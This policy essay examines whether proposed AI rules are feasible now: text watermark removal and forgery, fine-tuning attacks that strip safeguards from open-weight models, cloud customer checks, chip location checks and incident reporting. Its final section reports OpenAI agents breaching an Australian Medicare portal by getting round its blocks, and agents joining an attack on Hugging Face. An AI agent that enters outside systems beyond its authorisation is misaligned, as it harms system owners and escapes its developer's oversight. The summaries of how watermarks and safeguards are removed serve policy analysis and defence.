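The formula is an approximation, and a more cautious version that holds for any scores between 0 and 1 requires about 833 tokens before editing and 2,390 after. Predictable text requires even more, about four times as many tokens at the bias of 0.047 that the simulations used for text with less freedom in word choice. Random replacement is also a crude model of editing, since it leaves out paraphrase, translation and deleted sentences.

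OpenAI's figures allow a rough test of the formula on a real system. Starting from 92% detection at 400 tokens and a 1% false positive rate, the formula with a four-token window predicts about 45% detection after 10% replacement and 7% after 25%. OpenAI reported 66% and 17%, so the formula captures the general pattern of decline but underestimates detection for textGrain. A two-token window gives 65% and 23%, which is much closer. A company that wants a regulator to check its robustness claims could start by disclosing the window length.

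Short texts give weak evidence, so it makes sense to use a detector that can decline to answer. Delbianco and colleagues simulated one that reports "supported", "not supported" or "inconclusive". With 10% of the tokens replaced, it confirmed the mark in 24% of marked 200-token texts and 90% of marked 3,200-token texts, and most of the others were inconclusive. The method depends on calibrating the detector on texts like those it will be used on. When they calibrated it on clean text and then used it on texts with 15% of the tokens replaced, it reported "not supported" for between 80% and 99.8% of texts that did carry the mark. A company that tests only its own unedited output would make this mistake.

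### Removal and forgery

People can defeat a watermark by removing it or by forging it. Removal methods range from light editing, whose effect OpenAI measured, to machine paraphrase, which removed almost every watermark in Meta's tests. None of this takes much expertise, and Digital Trends' *OpenAI is adding invisible watermarks to ChatGPT and Codex* reports that a free tool for removing such watermarks was already circulating when textGrain launched.

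Anthropic concedes that a complete rewrite removes its mark, and adds that the result may hardly count as AI-generated any more. This is a fair point if a person does the rewriting, but text rewritten by another model is still AI-generated. Whether it ends up unmarked depends on whether the second model marks its own output. Claude's translations carry Claude's mark, for instance, because Claude chooses every word. As more companies comply, there will be fewer convenient ways to remove a mark, but one good unmarked model is enough to make removal possible. Marking translations also has an awkward result for honest users, since a speech that a person wrote in Polish and had Claude translate into English will test positive.

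Forgery gets less attention and may do more damage. An attacker can change a few words of a marked text to make it vile, and the detector will still attribute it to the company. *Constitution-Guided Watermarking* (2026) points out that the better a mark survives harmless edits, the better it survives malicious ones. Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, found this conflict throughout the field. Robust marks are open to forgery, and unforgeable marks, such as signed metadata, are easy to remove. Using both helps, but an attacker can strip the metadata and then edit the text.

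This matters for compliance because Article 50(2) requires marks to be both robust and reliable, and Puccetti counts resistance to forgery as part of reliability. He concludes that existing methods come close to meeting each requirement separately, but no single method meets them all. A company that does badly on one criterion can point to its good result on the other, and the law gives no guidance on which matters more.

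Some researchers try to avoid the conflict by tying the mark to the text's meaning as well as to individual words. *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google's SynthID* (2025) combined SynthID-Text with a meaning-based signal and raised the average F1 score across four classes of attack by 11.1%. In principle, such a signal should survive a paraphrase and fade when someone changes the content. But software that measures similarity of meaning can miss a negation or a changed name, as Delbianco and colleagues warn in another context, so the signal might survive if a forger inserted "not" into a company's safety advice.

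### Images and audio

Images and sound contain far more data in which to hide a watermark than text does. A picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels contains three million colour values, most of which can shift slightly without anyone noticing, while a 200-token text offers at most 200 choices of word. The Code's two-layer rule also suits these formats better, because a file can carry signed metadata. OpenAI attaches both layers to the images its models generate, using a SynthID watermark and metadata in the open C2PA format, which camera makers also use. Google offers SynthID for images, text, audio and video, and Digital Trends reports that the synthetic-voice company ElevenLabs has adopted it. For the image files Claude produces, Anthropic describes only C2PA metadata, which a screenshot does not preserve.

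OpenAI runs a page where anyone can check an image for the company's marks, but it restricts the textGrain detector to approved researchers and expert organisations. This difference in access probably indicates how confident the company is in each technology.

### Who can check

A reader of a suspicious text doesn't know which company's model might have produced it, and each detector recognises only its owner's key. Puccetti found that no marking method can meet the interoperability requirement unless providers agree with one another and with the authorities. One of his proposals is a central service, run by a trusted authority, that would check for signed metadata and then pass the text to each participating company's detector.

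Such a service would raise more false alarms than a single detector. If it consulted 20 detectors, each with a false positive rate of 1% and independent errors, a text written by a person would have an 18% chance of being wrongly flagged by at least one. To bring the combined rate back to 1%, each detector would need a rate of about 0.05%, and by the formula above the length needed for unedited text would rise from about 437 tokens to about 675. To meet the Code's deadline of February 2027, the companies therefore have to agree on how strict each detector must be as well as on a data format.

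TextSeal2 marks text with two keys, one of which the company can publish so that anyone can test for the watermark without asking permission. In Meta's experiments, the public key alone was enough to detect the watermark in 67% of 200-token answers. But an attacker could use the same key to check whether an edit meant to evade detection had worked, and Sander and colleagues did not examine most such attacks.

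Delbianco and colleagues observe that the Code's rule on restricted access also creates a poor incentive. A company may keep its detector closed while the detector is unreliable, and the company decides how much to spend on making it reliable.

A regulator could still check a provider without seeing its key. It would generate several hundred texts through ordinary accounts, mix them with several hundred texts by people, and ask the provider to sort them. A provider that marked nothing would do no better than chance, and the test would also show whether a detector wrongly flagged too many human texts. The regulator could then edit some of the texts and repeat the test. This would cost little and would answer the claim that outsiders can't verify compliance, but a regulator or an independent laboratory has to run the test before anybody can cite the result.

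### What remains of the case against marking

A company that runs its own model can now mark its text. The theorem about removing watermarks still holds, but it concerns marks that no attacker can strip, which Article 50(2) does not require. Two narrower goals can still fairly be called "not possible yet". No detector has been shown to work on machine-paraphrased text of the length people usually write, and companies have not yet demonstrated detection across providers.

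The objection that marking is expensive to run is weak for the large firms. Puccetti judged that marking text takes little computing compared with generating it, and Anthropic reports a negligible effect on speed. Meta kept TextSeal2 within 0.9% of the time that ordinary sampling takes. Its copy of textGrain added between 1 and 3 milliseconds per token, though a stripped-down version added only 0.2 to 0.4. The delay varies greatly by method. *Flip, Don't Shuffle* (2026) presents a scheme with half the delay of SynthID-Text and less than a six-thousandth of the delay of an early list-based watermark, so the early method's delay is a poor argument against marking because nobody needs to use that method. These measurements do not include the possible loss of customers or the cost of staffing a detection service.

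The claim that marking is ineffective has held up best. A watermark will label a great deal of text that people copy unchanged, which helps in estimating how much of a website is machine-written, for example. But it will rarely catch a student who asks a second model to rephrase an essay. The evidence supports a duty to mark much more strongly than it supports penalties based on a detector's result for one short text.

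The record hardly applies to developers of open-weight models. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all add their watermarks in the program that picks each token, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model runs that program themselves and can leave the watermark out. Puccetti suggests that these developers use "structural marking", which builds the mark into the model itself. The mark would then have to survive any further training by users.

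## Testing safeguards in open-weight models

Developers who publish a model's weights give up most of the controls tested in the previous two sections, because users can run the model without its watermark or classifiers. Developers also cannot see who uses the model, close an abuser's account or take the model back.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between closed and open-weight models with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. If they had found the same fault in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, OpenAI could have published a corrected model but could not have removed the copies on other people's computers.

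Users can also retrain the model. The dispute over SB 1047 showed that stripping safeguards this way is cheap, and Casper and colleagues report that people have published thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Most users do not need the skill to do this themselves. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, point out in their joint *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) that one professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for everybody else. A test therefore has to imitate the most capable likely attacker.

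### What a tamper-resistant safeguard has to do

Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard. A tamper-resistant safeguard is meant only to make restoring a harmful capability require substantial resources, while leaving the model useful for everything else. Safes are rated in a similar way. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of TL-15, which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

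Researchers usually express a safeguard's strength in fine-tuning steps. Each step processes a batch of texts and updates the model's weights once. Batch sizes vary, so step counts from different studies are hard to compare. An attack of 10,000 steps with 16 texts each has ten times as many steps as one of 1,000 steps with 64 texts each, but it uses only two and a half times as many texts (160,000 versus 64,000).

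Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so a good test should also report the costs of computing and of obtaining suitable data.

The remaining measure is how much ordinary ability the model loses. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) note that overwriting a model with noise would make it strongly tamper-resistant but useless. They also set a sensible upper limit on the attacker's computing budget, since someone who has a large fraction of the computing used to train the original model could train a new one without safeguards.

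Most of these studies use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking. The questions test expert knowledge close to dangerous information without being dangerous themselves. Each has four possible answers, so guessing scores 25%. The share of lost knowledge that an attack restores is therefore

(score after the attack − 25) / (score without the safeguard − 25)

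If a model scores 70% without the safeguard and 40% after an attack on the protected version, the attack has restored a third of the knowledge.

### Safeguards added after training

Tamirisa and colleagues called their method TAR, for "tampering attack resistance". They first scrambled the model's internal response to hazardous material. Then they simulated short fine-tuning attacks and adjusted the model to make them fail, repeating this cycle 750 times. They applied TAR to an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 and tested it with up to 26 kinds of attack, most of them 500 steps long.

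After these attacks, the model protected with TAR averaged 35.2% on the biology questions, against 70.5% for the model without a safeguard, so the attacks restored about 22% of the lost knowledge. The same attacks raised the scores of models with other safeguards to between 61% and 66%. But TAR cut accuracy on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. TAR was much less successful at preserving refusals. After tampering, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training.

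Qi and colleagues retested the public TAR models, mostly with attacks that Tamirisa and colleagues, the designers, had claimed the models could withstand. They ran each of three attacks from the original paper five times, with different random choices each time. The original scores fell within the range of the new results, so the designers had reported them accurately. But for each attack, the highest of the five scores was above 60%, close to the unprotected model's score.

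An average hides this weakness because an attacker can keep only the best copy. If an attack works one time in five, someone who tries ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

RepNoise is a safeguard whose designers reported that a protected model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 examples. The original test code had switched off random ordering of the data. When Qi and colleagues switched it on and repeated the attacks, some runs left the protected model almost as harmful as the unprotected one.

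Small changes to the format of the questions also affected the results. The first version of TAR scored 25% on the biology questions in the standard format, about the score expected from guessing. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's usual chat format, it scored above 45% without any retraining. The TAR team had by then found a fault in the first version's training data and released a second version. This version passed the chat-format test but often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense.

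| Test | No safeguard | TAR, first version | TAR, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, multiple choice | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| Programming | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests answered (lower is safer) | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |

Tamirisa and colleagues had measured ordinary ability with the multiple-choice test in the first row, where the loss was moderate, so they missed the collapse in tasks that required the model to write out an answer. The protected models also complied with more harmful requests of a general kind than the original did (last row), which is a drawback in a safety measure.

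Qi and colleagues report that the original TAR paper claimed resistance to 5,000 steps. A later version, which cites the retest, claims only "hundreds of steps". The method may still make attacks take more effort, and Qi and colleagues credit it as an early step. They tested two methods on fairly small models, so their results could not show that safeguards added after training must fail.

Wider evidence since then has been discouraging. *TamperBench* (Hossain, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering and found that current defences of this type largely failed once the attacks were properly tuned. According to Casper and colleagues, developers of such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but in tests by others, the best defence has resisted only several hundred steps.

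### Keeping dangerous material out of training

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute tried to prevent models from acquiring weapons-related knowledge in the first place. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data from which they had removed biology texts related to weapons.

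The filter first searched every document for terms on a blocklist, then sent those with at least two matches to a small classifier that checked whether the content was relevant. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing used for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every document the blocklist had caught, about 8% of the main training data. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability outside biology.

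The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text on the missing biology. They were more than ten times as resistant as models with the post-training safeguards that O'Brien and colleagues tested. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid one of those safeguards. Resistance to this kind of fine-tuning matters for companies that adapt a model to their own documents and don't want to make it dangerous.

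O'Brien and colleagues themselves ask whether 10,000 steps is enough. The attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia processors, or about $100 assuming a rent of $3 per processor-hour, which would not deter anyone who wanted to build a weapon. They think the data may be the real obstacle, since creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000. But an attacker would pay for the data only once and could then publish the restored model, so the cost protects the public only if nobody with the money and expertise chooses to pay it.

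Filtering also fails if someone supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant summary. Adding a post-training safeguard made them much worse at using such material, but no combination of defences withstood both retraining and information supplied in the prompt.

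How serious this is depends on how much a model helps someone who already has the right text. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the help is probably limited, because a person who can give the model a search tool can also use the tool directly. A model might still explain a paper that its user could not understand. Casper and colleagues ask whether models, like people, search for information less effectively when they don't know the subject. They knew of no direct test of this on large models.

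The experiments were also limited because the models were much weaker than commercial ones, had not been trained as chatbots and answered mainly multiple-choice questions. Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on attitudes. Other researchers who removed toxic text from training data did not reliably get safer models, perhaps because a model needs precise facts to explain virology but not to be rude. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly concludes that filtering works better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.

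Later work appears to support the main result. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites two studies from 2026 which found that undoing filtering takes orders of magnitude more fine-tuning computation than undoing other safeguards. One also found that filtering reduced the unwanted ability more in larger models, at sizes up to 1.8 billion parameters. This is encouraging because Tse and colleagues report that the gap in dangerous ability between a model with and without its safeguards grows with size. But commercial models can be a hundred times larger than those in the experiment.

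OpenAI researchers tried one form of filtering on gpt-oss and found it ineffective, according to Casper and colleagues, who suspect that the details of the method matter. Developers rarely publish those details, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether filtering failed because of how it was done or because the approach itself does not work.

### What a law could ask for now

No developer could comply with a law that required safeguards, or labels on AI-generated content, to survive any amount of retraining. Tse and colleagues warn that users can strip or circumvent even watermarks built into the weights. A law could instead require developers to filter data, test the model after retraining, release it in stages and document what the safeguards do not cover. Someone has already done each of these, at least in part.

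Filtering training data takes little computing power but must happen before training. A law requiring it would therefore have to give developers notice, and could not sensibly apply to a company that only adapts someone else's finished model. The law would also need a way to measure whether the filtering worked. O'Brien and colleagues could compare filtered models with an otherwise identical unfiltered one because their models were small, but a frontier developer might have to double its training budget to do the same.

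The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Other researchers later improved some of the model's dangerous abilities by retraining it on those genomes. There is no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare against, so nobody knows how much the filter achieved. Researchers could test this with less computing by training small models of several sizes, with and without the filter, and measuring how much computing it takes to recover the lost ability. The protein study used this design. Applying the results to a model of Evo 2's size would require extrapolation, but a regulator could check it.

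OpenAI has shown that a developer can test for the effects of retraining. Before releasing gpt-oss, it fine-tuned the model for harmful purposes to estimate what an attacker could get from it. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public evidence that leading open-weight developers tested their models rigorously, and noted that Meta generally published no figures on the dangerous capabilities of its Llama models. This is evidence that other developers have not done the tests, and OpenAI's example makes it hard for a large company to argue that they are impossible.

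Such a duty would need to set a limit on the budget assumed for the attacker, including computing, data, expert time and repeated attempts. SB 1047's fine-tuning clause had no such limit. Even a thorough test gives only a minimum estimate of the danger, because a better attack may exist. Tse and colleagues recommend giving auditors full access to the weights and repeating the relevant tests after any material change to the model, such as new training data or new tools.

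Staged release helps because a developer can still change its plans before it publishes the weights. Z.AI says it gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners for testing first, then offered wider access through its own servers, and published the weights last. This is a commercial example of staged release, though Z.AI helped write the framework that recommends the practice. It would be useful to know what the partners found and whether Z.AI changed anything as a result.

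Some technical alternatives are much less mature. A developer could in theory publish an encrypted model that users can run only with the developer's help, but Casper and colleagues report that existing methods can handle only tens of millions of parameters. They can't be used for a model thousands of times larger, and a law that relied on them would fail the "not possible yet" test.

Documentation is the easiest duty to meet. A developer could state what it filtered, which modifications it tested, the worst result from repeated attacks and how much the safeguard reduced the model's ordinary abilities. Qi and colleagues recommend such precision because vague claims of durability give policymakers a false sense of security. A duty to document would not make a model safer by itself, but it would let outsiders retest claims for which they now have only the developer's word.

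Filtering could also change what courts expect of a developer under the ordinary duty of reasonable care. If it works at full scale using less than 1% of training compute, a developer that skipped it would find it harder to defend releasing a model that criminals can easily modify.

### The EU's code and the dispute over release conditions

The EU's AI Act exempts open-source developers from some documentation duties unless their models pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Signatories to the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, agree to give such models safeguards that are robust enough against attacks, including fine-tuning, given how they release the model. The code's examples include filtering training data and giving access in stages. The code doesn't prohibit releasing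 weights or specify how many retraining steps a safeguard must survive, so signatories have to justify their own standards.

Advocates of open models object to strict conditions because openness has large benefits. Tse and colleagues, who support conditions for some releases, list many of these benefits. Outsiders can inspect an open model, researchers can study how it works, hospitals can run it without sending patient data elsewhere, and speakers of neglected languages can adapt it. Defenders against cyberattacks can run it on their own machines. Advocates add that a release does little harm if it only gives people abilities they can already get cheaply from other tools. They would therefore judge a release by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what already exists.

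Marginal risk is a reasonable measure for one release but a poor one for a long series. Suppose each new model is 5% more dangerous than the last, and each developer compares its model only with the one before. After ten releases the danger will have grown 63%, though nobody approved an increase of more than 5%. Tse and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend periodic reviews of the cumulative trend. A regulator could also keep the baseline fixed for several years.

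Supporters of conditions on release point out that a mistaken release cannot be undone. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a model they keep on their own servers. They propose full release if the risk would remain acceptable even after malicious retraining, staged or restricted release if it would not but safeguards could make it tolerable, and no release beyond specified danger thresholds. Models well below the frontier would face only light checks, which partly addresses the concern about small developers.

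The two sides disagree most about whether an open release helps defenders faster than attackers, and fine-tuning tests on a single model can't settle that. They might find it easier to agree on releasing two versions of a model. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that companies with closed models could offer the public a filtered version and give trusted users the full one. An open-weight developer could do something similar by publishing the filtered weights and keeping the full model on its own servers for approved biologists. Everyone else would get a model that knows less biology, and the developer would have to vet the biologists.

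## Demonstrating administrative duties: customer checks and incident reports

A developer that gives its full model only to approved biologists needs staff to check applicants and keep records, but it needs no new science. The same is true of checking who rents large amounts of computing power and of reporting accidents, two duties that legislators have proposed for AI companies or their suppliers. An opponent can hardly call either duty impossible, but can reasonably argue that it costs too much or misses the people it is meant to catch. In a useful demonstration, an office does the work and reports whom the duty covers, what staff write down, how long each case takes and how many cases they miss.

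### Checking the biggest cloud customers

Few developers own enough chips to train a large model, so most rent them from cloud companies. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require those companies to verify the identity of their largest AI customers, much as banks do. They suggested an initial threshold of roughly the computing used to train GPT-4, which would have covered only a handful of models in 2023.

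A provider can apply such a threshold without looking at a customer's data, because it bills by the chip-hour and knows how fast its chips are. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second can perform 3.6 × 10^18 in an hour. A customer would need about 28 million chip-hours to reach 10^26 operations, or 10,000 chips running for 116 days. Chips rarely run at full speed, so this method overestimates how many operations the customer has performed, and the provider would start its checks slightly early.

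The provider would record the company's registration, directors and beneficial owners (people who control the company or own at least a quarter of it). It would ask what the computing was for, watch for customers who approached the threshold through later purchases, and report those who matched a high-risk profile, such as firms with unexplained funding. Egan and Heim expect the identity records to be easy to obtain because companies already give them to their banks.

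Checking a customer's stated purpose is harder. Some cloud services encrypt customers' work so that the provider cannot see it, and running a large model can need as much computing as training one. Egan and Heim suggest looking at the type of cluster and how its chips are connected, which the provider knows from the order. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites software that identified AI training from signals such as power use with 95% accuracy. It achieved this under cooperative conditions, and nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work. Even without disguise, if 1% of jobs were AI training and the software were equally accurate on training and other jobs, only about one in six of the jobs it flagged would be training.

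### The Commerce Department's proposed rule

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a much broader scheme. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required every American provider of rented computing infrastructure to verify its foreign customers, regardless of how much they bought. It would also have covered free trials and some proxy services.

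Providers would have collected each customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and IP addresses. They would have kept the records for two years after the customer closed or last used the account. Each year they would also have certified their procedures and reported how often they had failed to verify someone. After public feedback, Commerce left out national identity numbers as too burdensome to check.

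Under a separate duty, a provider would have had 15 days to report any training run by a foreign customer that could produce a large AI model capable of aiding cyberattacks. The report would have given the run's estimated number of operations, its dates, the type of chip and the security around the model's weights. Commerce left the technical definition of such a model to later notices, so providers could not work out in advance how many reports they would have to file.

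Commerce was also unsure how many companies the rule covered, and estimated between 25 and 1,837. The higher figure includes all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, though Commerce thought most of them probably did not resell cloud services. It estimated an average of 20 minutes to identify a customer and keep the record, and another 20 for a training report, but cited no trial for either estimate.

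A provider could have run a cheap trial in which its staff checked a few hundred real foreign applicants, mixed with false identities supplied by testers. The staff would have reported how many false identities passed and how long the slowest tenth of cases took, since an average time can hide difficult cases, such as a firm owned through three other firms in different countries.

Such a trial would probably also have exposed a weakness in the rule. Providers had to verify only foreigners, so a foreign hacker had an obvious reason to claim to be American. Commerce asked for comments on whether providers could use the basic data to tell foreigners from Americans. If they could not, they would have to verify Americans too, which would mean far more checks.

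Industry had made its main objections in response to a preliminary notice in 2021, which drew 21 comments. Commenters generally supported verifying customers, but most expected substantial costs. Some raised European and Californian privacy law, and some thought that skilled criminals would evade any check. Commerce replied that companies could design procedures to suit their risks, or earn an exemption by running a good anti-abuse programme. It also argued that privacy law either did not protect the data or allowed companies to collect it for this purpose.

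The warning about losing business to foreign rivals concerned another part of the plan, which would let the government bar or restrict customers from particular countries. Those restrictions would give customers much more reason to leave than an identity form would. Egan and Heim similarly oppose a blanket ban on Chinese use of American cloud services, which could push customers towards Chinese suppliers.

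Foreign resellers, which buy American computing power and sell it on, are a harder practical problem, because the American provider may never deal with the final customer. The rule would have required providers to make their resellers run equivalent checks, and to drop within 30 days any reseller they knew had not corrected its failings. But Commerce could not estimate how many foreign resellers there were, because providers keep that information confidential. A provider could have helped by checking a sample of its own resellers and publishing how many could name their customers.

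The 2024 text was only a proposal. President Trump revoked the executive order behind its AI and reseller provisions in January 2025, although the basic identity checks rested on an earlier order from 2021. In California, SB 1047 included customer checks but was vetoed, and SB 53 did not restore them. Ansari argues that the revoked order showed cloud reporting to be feasible in practice, and says it imposed identity checks. But the order only told Commerce to propose them, so it is weak evidence that providers can carry them out.

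### What the banks' experience shows

Banks have checked customers for decades, and both sides can use their record. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion complying with financial crime rules in 2022. That figure is a poor guide to the cost of their own scheme, which would affect a few customers of a few large providers. It is somewhat more relevant to Commerce's rule, which also covered small accounts, but it includes much more than identity checks.

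The history of enforcement may be more useful. From 1972 to 1985, regulators did not enforce the reporting duties in the Bank Secrecy Act, and few banks complied. In 1985 the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, and reports from banks then rose sharply. Banks could have filed the reports all along, so their earlier failure to comply was not a sign that the duty was unworkable.

Some customers also adapted to the rules. Banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, so these customers split their money into smaller deposits. Congress later made this practice, called structuring, a crime. An AI developer could similarly divide a training run of 10^26 operations among four cloud companies, so that each handled only 2.5 × 10^25. The companies could catch this by comparing records, but American antitrust law may restrict what competitors can share. A government office that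 received all the records could add them up if the customer used the same name with each company or the office could trace the common owner.

This is why Ansari rates the use of providers' billing records as "currently deployable" but customer checks only as "near-term", meaning they need engineering effort but no fundamental research. A single provider can check its own customers, but it cannot show by itself that the system catches someone who uses several providers.

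### Checking where a chip is

Cloud checks do not cover chips that a company runs in its own building, including any smuggled past American export controls. One proposed remedy is to have each chip prove its location.

The usual method of checking a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A server at a known address sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server times the reply. Light travels 300,000 kilometres per second and the signal has to go there and back, so a reply after 5 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 750 kilometres away. The real distance is usually much shorter, since light moves about a third more slowly in optical fibre and cables rarely run straight. If the server is in Singapore, a 5-millisecond reply rules out China but not Malaysia or Indonesia. A second server elsewhere can narrow the area.

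A smuggler can add delay to a chip's reply but cannot remove it, so making a distant chip look close would require extracting its key and putting it in a machine near the server. The method therefore depends on how well the hardware protects the key. A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, because a congested connection also causes delay. A chip that is switched off or disconnected does not reply at all, so a rule would have to say what happens to its owner.

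A convincing trial would use chips at known addresses on ordinary networks, with a hostile team trying to forge replies. Its results would include how many honest owners failed the check and how many forgeries succeeded.

Even a perfect location check cannot show who is using a chip or what for. The chip may sit legally in Malaysia while a customer in another country rents it over the internet. A regulator would learn more from counting the operations a chip performs, but Ansari classifies this kind of metering as needing research. He cites estimates of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough chips have it. Nvidia's H100 chips already have counters, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and anyone with access to the chip's firmware interfaces can reach them. An opponent therefore has a much stronger case for calling metering "not possible yet" than for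 saying the same of a location check.

### Two reporting clocks

Once a developer knows about an incident, reporting it takes little work. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it. RAISE gives them 72 hours after they either determine that an incident has occurred or know enough to reasonably believe that one has. Both laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

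The incident report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description in plain language, and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of a model. Someone who knew those facts could probably write it in an hour. Companies that handle Europeans' personal data must already report a breach to the authorities within 72 hours, though they may supply the details later.

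A 2026 case shows how much these deadlines would have achieved. In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare health insurance scheme. Prime Minister Albanese dated the breach to 18 June, which was already 19 June in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released to the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. The table uses Australian dates and adds the deadlines that the American rules would have set if they had applied.

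| Event | Date | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Agent enters the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI has recorded the incident internally | 12 August, at the latest | 54 |
| A 72-hour clock runs out | 15 August | 57 |
| A 15-day clock runs out | 27 August | 69 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 83 |
| Services Australia reads the email | 11 September | 84 |
| Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 15 September | 88 |

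Most of the delay came before OpenAI knew what had happened, so neither a 15-day nor a 72-hour reporting deadline would have shortened those first 54 days. But the company then took at least 29 days to tell Australia. A 15-day deadline would have brought that notice forward by two weeks, and a 72-hour deadline by nearly four.

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating and then give a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. A rule can deal with this by asking for a brief first report and corrections later. The Commerce proposal did so for training runs, allowing 15 days for the first report and 15 days from the discovery of an error to correct it.

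### Would the laws have applied?

Probably neither law would have required a report about the Medicare portal, even if both had been in force and had reached an incident in Australia. Gluck finds their definitions of a critical safety incident identical. They cover four things:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means at least 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or $1 billion of damage;
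- loss of control of a model that causes death, injury or loss of property;
- a model that deceives its own developer to evade controls, in a way that shows materially increased risk.

The portal held aggregate statistics, and OpenAI and the Australian government both reported no evidence that the agent had reached patients' data. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) quotes the prime minister as saying that the agent found a way around the portal's blocks. However, those blocks were Australia's controls, and the fourth definition concerns the developer's controls.

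Reports under the two laws would also have gone to California's Office of Emergency Services and New York's Department of Financial Services. Gluck lists no duty to tell the victim. A legislator who wants a foreign health agency to hear about a break-in promptly would need a different clause, with a lower threshold for harm and a duty to notify the affected system's owner. This case suggests that a developer could comply, since OpenAI identified the agency and wrote to it without any such law.

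### What the records could show

OpenAI had the records it needed to find the Medicare incident but had not searched them. It discovered the breach in a retrospective review of what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal*, the company launched the review partly because its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in July. The records were detailed enough for OpenAI to tell Services Australia that the agent had read parts of some program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file.

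METR, an outside organisation that tests AI models, also examined what the agents did in the Hugging Face case. It reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Hugging Face's server logs might show the requests it received, but probably not what the agents wrote to one another. Counts like METR's require a stored record of each agent's messages. A developer that claims it cannot keep such records for its own test runs now has to explain why OpenAI could.

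Keeping records does not ensure that anyone looks at them in time. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on the 16th, but OpenAI did not conclude until the 20th that its agents had probably been responsible. The Medicare portal's operators also failed to notice their intruder, and Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had missed it. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery also gives a company a reason not to look closely for incidents. RAISE's "reasonable belief" standard reduces this problem slightly, because a developer cannot wait for certainty before reporting, but someone must still have seen the facts.

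A law could require developers to search the records of their agents' activity at fixed intervals, such as every week, for signs of access to outside systems. OpenAI's review is useful evidence that a large developer can search at this scale, though it does not show what the search missed. Testers could place harmless, invented violations among real records and measure how many the search found and how long it took. They should also count false alarms, since even a rate of one in a million would mean thousands of cases to review in a search of billions of runs.

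The company's own records have limits too. OpenAI's statement that it found no evidence of access to patients' data covers only what its search turned up. Australian investigators had to examine the server itself before they could rely on that statement. This is a reason to require early notice, while the victim's own logs still exist.

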